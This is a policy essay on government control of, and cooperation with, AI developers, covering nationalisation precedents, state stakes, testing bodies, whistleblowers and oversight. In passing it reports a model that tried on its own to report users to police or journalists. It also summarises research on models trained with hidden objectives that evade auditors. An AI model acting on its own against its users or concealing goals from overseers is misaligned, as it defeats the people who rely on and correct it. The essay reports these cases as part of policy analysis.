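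Civilian control of nuclear technology did not bring openness or competition. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nearly all information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and companies couldn't own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission sponsored radiation experiments on people who hadn't properly consented, and much of the public learned of them only in the 1990s. The commission also both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, a conflict that Congress ended by breaking up the agency in 1974.

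The Act is also a warning to allies. British scientists had helped build the bomb, but the new law cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, and close cooperation didn't resume until 1958. Congress could do the same to any country that joins an American-led AI partnership.

The comparison with the atomic bomb fails in an important way because AI began in private hands. The government paid for the bomb from the start, owned the factories and was the only customer. To take over AI, it would have to compensate investors, keep researchers who could resign, and decide what to do about the many businesses and individuals who already depend on the products.

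A closer precedent is the First World War, when President Woodrow Wilson took control of the privately owned railways in December 1917. The government compensated their owners and returned the lines in 1920, so wartime control of an industry can be temporary if the law sets out how it ends. A railway is much the same when its owners get it back, but a government could copy an AI company's weights and learn its methods before returning it.

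Radio turned out differently. The US Navy took over private stations during the First World War, then encouraged General Electric to set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in 1919 to keep the industry out of foreign control. RCA and its partners pooled their patents and dominated American radio until the Justice Department sued them under competition law in 1930. Private ownership survived, but the government had helped create the kind of incumbent that small AI companies now fear.

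### Would a government stake help?

President Trump has ruled out nationalising the leading AI developers but not buying part of them. When TIME asked about taking shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He had already raised the idea in June (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 percent stake in July, and its chief executive suggested that other leading AI companies give the same to a public fund. Anthropic and the administration deny having discussed a stake in Anthropic.

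Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reported that Trump said in November it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia, but it reported no decision or earlier talks. The day before his comments, Nvidia's board had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, allegedly under heavy pressure from the White House. If the allegation is true, the government can already influence who runs a company without owning a stake in it.

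Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) describes his bill for a one-time tax, paid in shares, that would give a public fund half of every AI company with $200 million in yearly AI sales. Sanders expects the fund to be worth nearly $7 trillion and to pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* says the bill has virtually no chance of passing and notes that Norway's public fund, which Sanders admires, holds no more than 10 percent of any company.

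Sharing AI profits with the public is a reasonable aim, especially if AI puts many people out of work. But a government stake in AI companies does little for security, and its voting rights matter more than the money. A 5 percent holding without special rights gives the government income but very little control. At U.S. Steel, by contrast, a "golden share" lets the government veto some company decisions. Under Sanders's bill, a president who filled the commission with loyalists could have great influence over every leading developer.

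Even a small stake in an AI company could make the government a worse regulator. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. That would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Officials might then hesitate to delay a dangerous model, or might favour the company over a competitor in which the government has no stake.

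This problem already exists outside AI. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counts 41 companies in which the government has taken stakes during Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato analyst Tad DeHaven compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. He says the administration acquired the stakes without approval from Congress, whereas Congress authorised the 2008 bank rescues. Trump personally owns Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently. DeHaven expects the new Democratic Congress to investigate the government's stakes.

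### Control without ownership

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 opinion essay in the Cairo Review, predicts that the United States will tighten its control of AI companies in stages. Officials would first demand information about models, then set conditions on their release, and then bring developers into classified work. They would seriously consider a takeover only if those steps failed or a crisis struck, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a model with frightening new abilities. The essay mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization", but treats it as emergency planning rather than a policy.

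China's government has less need to seize its AI companies because it can already direct them. It registers their models, controls much of the computing power they need, buys their products and gives them informal instructions. It can also gain a seat on a company's board with a tiny investment, as it did in 2021 when a state-backed firm bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary.

A full takeover could also damage the Chinese developers Beijing wants to control, because they rely on the freedom to experiment and on talented engineers who might leave. The Cairo Review suggests that Beijing would consider harsher measures if an indispensable company resisted its guidance, a model caused a political or security disaster, or war over Taiwan threatened. Even then, Beijing would probably start with stricter licences and compulsory access to models.

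These are one writer's predictions, and Chinese decisions about AI companies are hard to observe from outside. But the essay gives a recent example of the security dilemma between the two countries. Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let a private company withhold important AI from the state, and that belief could encourage Beijing to tighten its control over its own companies.

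## Which rules would keep cooperation accountable?

Cooperation would be easier to trust if the law made governments and companies publish their agreements, protected employees who report wrongdoing, and limited what agencies may do with AI. Most of these rules resemble ones that already work, at least partly, elsewhere in government. The main difficulty is enforcing them against a president who can dismiss many of the enforcers. Rules are therefore most reliable when several institutions can check compliance separately.

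### A legal basis for testing

Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, so a president who dislikes its findings can rename it, replace its staff or give it different work. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, calls it "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

A statute could set CAISI's duties and fund it properly. Egan and colleagues want to make it the government's lead body on AI risks, with $59.2 million a year. Low pay is much of the problem. The best-paid job in NIST's 2025 budget for AI evaluation paid $164,000, while OpenAI was offering evaluators between $200,000 and $370,000 plus shares.

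Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law offers much less. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). It provides $20 million a year, although Obernolte thinks CAISI needs about $100 million (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). By mid-September the full House had not voted on this or any of the related AI bills (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A Senate bill from February would require audits of temporary fellows (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*), which would be a useful check if the fellows came from companies that CAISI tests.

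A statute can make a safety body independent of the department it works with. In 1974, Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, from the Department of Transportation so that it could criticise the department freely. The board can't order anyone to do anything, but it publishes its findings, and by its own count regulators and companies adopt about four-fifths of its recommendations. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, was not established by statute. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American phone networks. A bill from November 2026, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a similar board by law, with published criteria for choosing cases but no power to punish anyone (ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI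 Cyberthreats*).

Congress could also fund CAISI without yearly votes. Egan and colleagues don't recommend this, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's experience suggests it might not be enough. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, but only when its director requests it. In February 2025 Trump's acting director announced that he wouldn't request any money for the next quarter.

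A statute also cannot guarantee that CAISI's director keeps the job. After the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in Trump v. Slaughter, European data protection authorities questioned whether the Federal Trade Commission was still independent, according to Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026). Congress would be safer relying on duties that outlast any director, such as a requirement to send every test result to congressional committees.

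OpenAI proposes compulsory CAISI evaluations of the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The deadline is fair to developers, who shouldn't have to wait indefinitely for an understaffed agency. But it would also let a government quietly cancel the requirement by cutting CAISI's budget.

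### Publishing agreements and test results

Secret agreements make it hard to see whether officials have favoured a company or ignored a bad test result. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House sent its draft testing standards to the leading developers for comment but did not publish them. Those companies could influence rules that their smaller competitors couldn't read.

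A law could require agencies to publish each agreement within 60 days and each test result when the model goes on sale. It would need an exception for details that would help an attacker or expose an intelligence source. To keep that exception narrow, the law could require a named official to sign a written reason for every deletion and could let congressional committees see the full text. The secrecy could end after two years unless the official renewed it.

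Requiring every developer to publish test results would also stop companies that disclose problems from looking worse than those that stay silent. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, when prompted to show initiative, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. Egan and colleagues write that Anthropic was criticised for this, although later tests found similar behaviour in other leading models. They also mention a developer whose lawyers reportedly advised against helping the government test for weapons risks, because the results might lead to lawsuits or regulation. If testing stays voluntary, compulsory publication could persuade such a company to withdraw from it, so it would be best to require both testing and publication.

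Congress has dealt with a similar problem in foreign policy. After senators discovered secret military commitments abroad, Congress passed the Case Act of 1972, which required the State Department to send it every international agreement within 60 days. Secret agreements go only to the foreign affairs committees. Administrations could avoid the requirement by calling an arrangement non-binding, until Congress extended the requirement to important non-binding arrangements in 2022. A publication law for AI would have to cover voluntary agreements from the start, since most current agreements are voluntary.

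Deadlines also need to be enforceable, since the government has already missed one for releasing the surveillance court's latest ruling. A publication law could let journalists or companies ask a judge to order the release when the government misses a deadline.

### Protecting staff who report wrongdoing

Employees often know about a danger long before officials do, but they can lose a great deal by speaking up. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many risks that worry AI researchers aren't illegal yet.

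The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. It would forbid retaliation against current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation, a security weakness that could let foreigners steal AI technology, or a failure to deal with a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

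Hastings-Woodhouse would go further for employees of a centralised project. A representative could argue an employee's case while the employee stayed anonymous, and the law would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This standard would help a researcher who had a worrying test result but couldn't yet prove that the danger was substantial and specific.

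Whistleblower laws in finance have had mixed results. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud, but the legal scholar Richard Moberly found that employees won only 3.6 percent of first-stage decisions in the law's first three years. Some of those who lost presumably had weak claims, but retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Rewards may work better than protection alone. The Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2 billion to people whose tips led to successful cases.

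Secret work needs a separate route for complaints, because an engineer who discovers that her company is helping an agency spy illegally can't take classified documents to a newspaper. Intelligence employees can complain to an inspector general, who passes urgent complaints to Congress through the agency's head. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. Trump fired the inspector general the following year. AI company staff with security clearances should be able to complain directly to the intelligence committees.

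### Who watches secret work?

Congressional intelligence committees can call witnesses, read classified files and cut an agency's budget. In the 1970s a Senate investigation led by Frank Church exposed illegal spying on Americans and prompted Congress to create the surveillance court. But the committees depend on what agencies tell them. In March 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Senator Ron Wyden knew this was false, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying so. The public found out from Edward Snowden three months later.

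Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new Democratic majorities plan to investigate federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a single panel on AI because they want to protect their own responsibilities. If they block it, the armed services, intelligence and commerce committees might each see only part of a government-industry agreement.

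Inspectors general work inside agencies and can read the original records, which helps them find what others miss. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. Judges had approved every application. But inspectors general can lose their jobs too. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

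The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it approved about 34,000 applications and rejected about a dozen, although its presiding judge said in 2013 that it had required substantial changes to about a quarter of the matters it handled over three months. A more serious weakness, which the Page case showed, is that a judge can't consider facts that the FBI leaves out. Since 2015 the court has been able to call on independent lawyers to argue against the government. It has no general authority over agreements between agencies and AI companies.

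The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has a good record, but dismissals have since weakened it. In 2014 it reported that it knew of no terrorism investigation in which the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference, and Congress ended the collection the next year. Trump's dismissals in January 2025 left the board with one member, too few to issue official reports. Two of the dismissed members sued. In November 2026 their lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that Congress had moved the board out of the president's office to keep it independent (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). James (2026) warns in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the case could affect other agencies.

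Congress created the board to review counterterrorism, so even a restored board would mostly be unable to review work such as testing a model's hacking ability or protecting its weights. Congress could extend the board's remit to AI. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, calls for wider coverage and independent oversight under the Privacy Act of 1974, the main law on the records federal agencies keep about people.

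An expiry date gives Congress another kind of control, because officials have to justify a power to keep it. Common Dreams' *As Spying Renewal Stalls in Congress, Trump Pulls Plug on Pulte* reports that members of Congress blocked an extension of Section 702 in June 2026 because it lacked reforms and they distrusted Bill Pulte, then acting intelligence director. But the surveillance continued, which left the government under less pressure to compromise. An expiry date for AI powers should end the activity as well as the law.

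### Contract terms and bills on government use

A contract can forbid uses that the law allows, as Anthropic tried to do in its dispute with the Pentagon. Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* (2026) proposes four minimum terms for government contracts: purpose limits, the ability to audit, incident reporting and enforceable remedies.

Microsoft's experience in Israel suggests that a supplier's terms of use can restrain a government customer when outsiders help expose violations. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated, and in September it cut off some of the unit's services. But it acted only after the press reports, and the unit could look for another supplier.

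The government could put the same limits in every AI contract. Companies would then not have to fight for limits alone, and their chief executives could not invent their own. Standard contract clauses already give the government a way to do this. In spring 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, drafted one on data ownership, licensing and the use of "American AI systems" (Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The weakness is that the administration writes such clauses itself and can remove them.

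Limits set by presidential policy have the same weakness. In June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, which had centred on civil rights and privacy safeguards. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the new memorandum requires military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The limits in a contract that refers only to "current policy" could therefore change without either side amending it.

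Only Congress can set limits that bind every agency and supplier, but the main AI bills of 2026 deal mostly with developers.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Regulate large developers and order a study of officials' informal pressure on AI companies | June discussion draft, since split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Require safety plans, incident reports and outside reviews | Introduced in July; one sponsor is rewriting it |
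| American AI Security Act | Make developers give the NSA access to powerful models before release | Introduced in November; in committee |
| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer proposal | Regulate AI safety more broadly | Outline published in November |

The study of informal pressure described in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) comes closest to limiting the government, but a study doesn't forbid anything. The American AI Security Act would increase the NSA's power. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, although the NSA would have only 30 days for its review, or 60 with an extension (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). If Congress passes such a bill, it should forbid the NSA from using what it learns in the reviews for its own hacking without separate approval.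 The last proposal in the table comes from *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

In April 2024 the House passed a narrower bill to stop agencies from avoiding warrants by buying data, but the Senate never voted on it. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that police carry out a search when they make Google hand over location data for phones near a crime scene. That ruling concerned data that police demand, so it doesn't settle whether they may buy similar data from a broker.

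### Limits built into government AI

If AI systems replace officials who might refuse an illegal order, the systems could be built to refuse it too. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should train agents to refuse illegal actions, and that this matters most for agents that exercise government power. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that obey their user even when this means breaking the law and that, unlike human henchmen, don't have to fear prison.

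American soldiers must already disobey clearly unlawful orders. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, even though he said he was following orders. But most of the soldiers there had obeyed. An AI system might refuse such orders more consistently because it doesn't fear its commander, but a mistake in its training could make every copy fail in the same way.

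Deciding what is lawful is harder. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers wrote secret memos approving the CIA's use of waterboarding. An AI system that treated such memos as binding would have helped with it, but a system that rejected its government's legal advice whenever it disagreed would be making policy itself. A reasonable compromise is for the system to refuse only clear violations and send doubtful cases to a human who must sign the order and keep a record.

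The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic discourages suppliers from training military models to refuse illegal orders, because a company that did so could also be accused of manipulating its product. Congress could remove that risk by requiring such refusals.

AI systems need a separate check for hidden loyalties. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only question the model. Auditors of government AI would therefore need the same access, and security clearances for secret systems. Even then, they might miss a loyalty planted by an insider who knows how they search.

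Exclusive access to powerful AI is easier to address. Courts, legislators and inspectors general could have models as capable as those the executive uses, from more than one supplier. Congress did something similar in 1974, when it created the Congressional Budget Office so that it wouldn't have to rely on the president's figures. With a good model, a committee's staff could check thousands of pages of surveillance records for searches that broke the rules. But Congress may not keep funding such tools, since it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save money. A model is also little use to a committee if the agency withholds the records.

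### Who writes the limits?

Whoever decides what government AI will refuse gains power over the government. A company could write its chief executive's politics into these rules. A president could define criticism of his policies as unlawful, and a party about to lose an election could write rules that obstruct its successor. Voters who elect a new government expect different policies, and they would be right to object if the AI systems still followed the old ones.

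The best reply is that a system without limits also gives somebody power, because it obeys whoever controls it at the time. Limits can at least be public and narrow, and they can change with the law instead of making one party's policies permanent. Congress could set the main rules, courts could interpret them, and outside auditors could check that a model follows them, so no single person would control all three steps.

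The problem remains because Congress is slow, a model may face a situation in a war that no legislator imagined, and one party might control both Congress and the presidency. It therefore makes sense to start with a few prohibitions that people from different parties already accept, such as those against falsifying election results or arresting legislators for how they vote.

### One attempted theft, step by step

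Suppose foreign spies use an engineer's stolen password to start copying a developer's model weights. They also hijack the account of an American customer, who has 200 private conversations stored there, to hide their activity. The developer wants help from the NSA. With good rules, the exchange could work like this:

| Question | Rule | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| What does the company share? | Server addresses, malicious code, login times and the spies' own activity in the account, but not the customer's 200 conversations | The company sends everything to please officials |
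| Who sees it? | A civilian agency first, then named NSA analysts working on the theft | Analysts pass it to colleagues investigating something else |
| What do they delete? | Unrelated personal details within 30 days, and the rest after a year unless the investigation is still open | The agency keeps everything by never closing the investigation |
| Who checks? | An inspector general compares the agency's records with the company's, and a court must approve any search of the customer's messages | The president dismisses the inspector general |
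| What do they publish? | The agreement, plus yearly totals of reports, people affected, uses for other purposes and violations | The agency calls the totals secret |

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already contains some of these protections. Before sharing a report, a company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. The government may use the report only for listed purposes, but these include investigating some serious crimes, so the data can still be used in a case about something other than the threat. To get the law's protection from lawsuits, companies generally have to send reports through the Department of Homeland Security instead of directly to the NSA.

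That law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. The House has voted to extend it to 2035 in the yearly defence bill, but the Senate has been slow to take up its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It is also less clear that the law covers distillation, in which a rival may only have asked questions through paid accounts. A bill introduced in October would have NIST and industry agree on a definition of distillation attacks and publish voluntary standards for detecting them (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*).

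The inspector general could check a random sample of reports instead of reading every one. If 5 percent of the agency's files broke the deletion rule, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent did, that chance would fall to 45 percent, and the inspector general would need about 300 files to raise it to 95 percent again. Random sampling is therefore a good way to catch general carelessness, but it could easily miss one official who looks up a political opponent. To catch that official, the agency would have to record every search and the reason for it, and the inspector general would have to examine all searches for politicians, journalists and judges.
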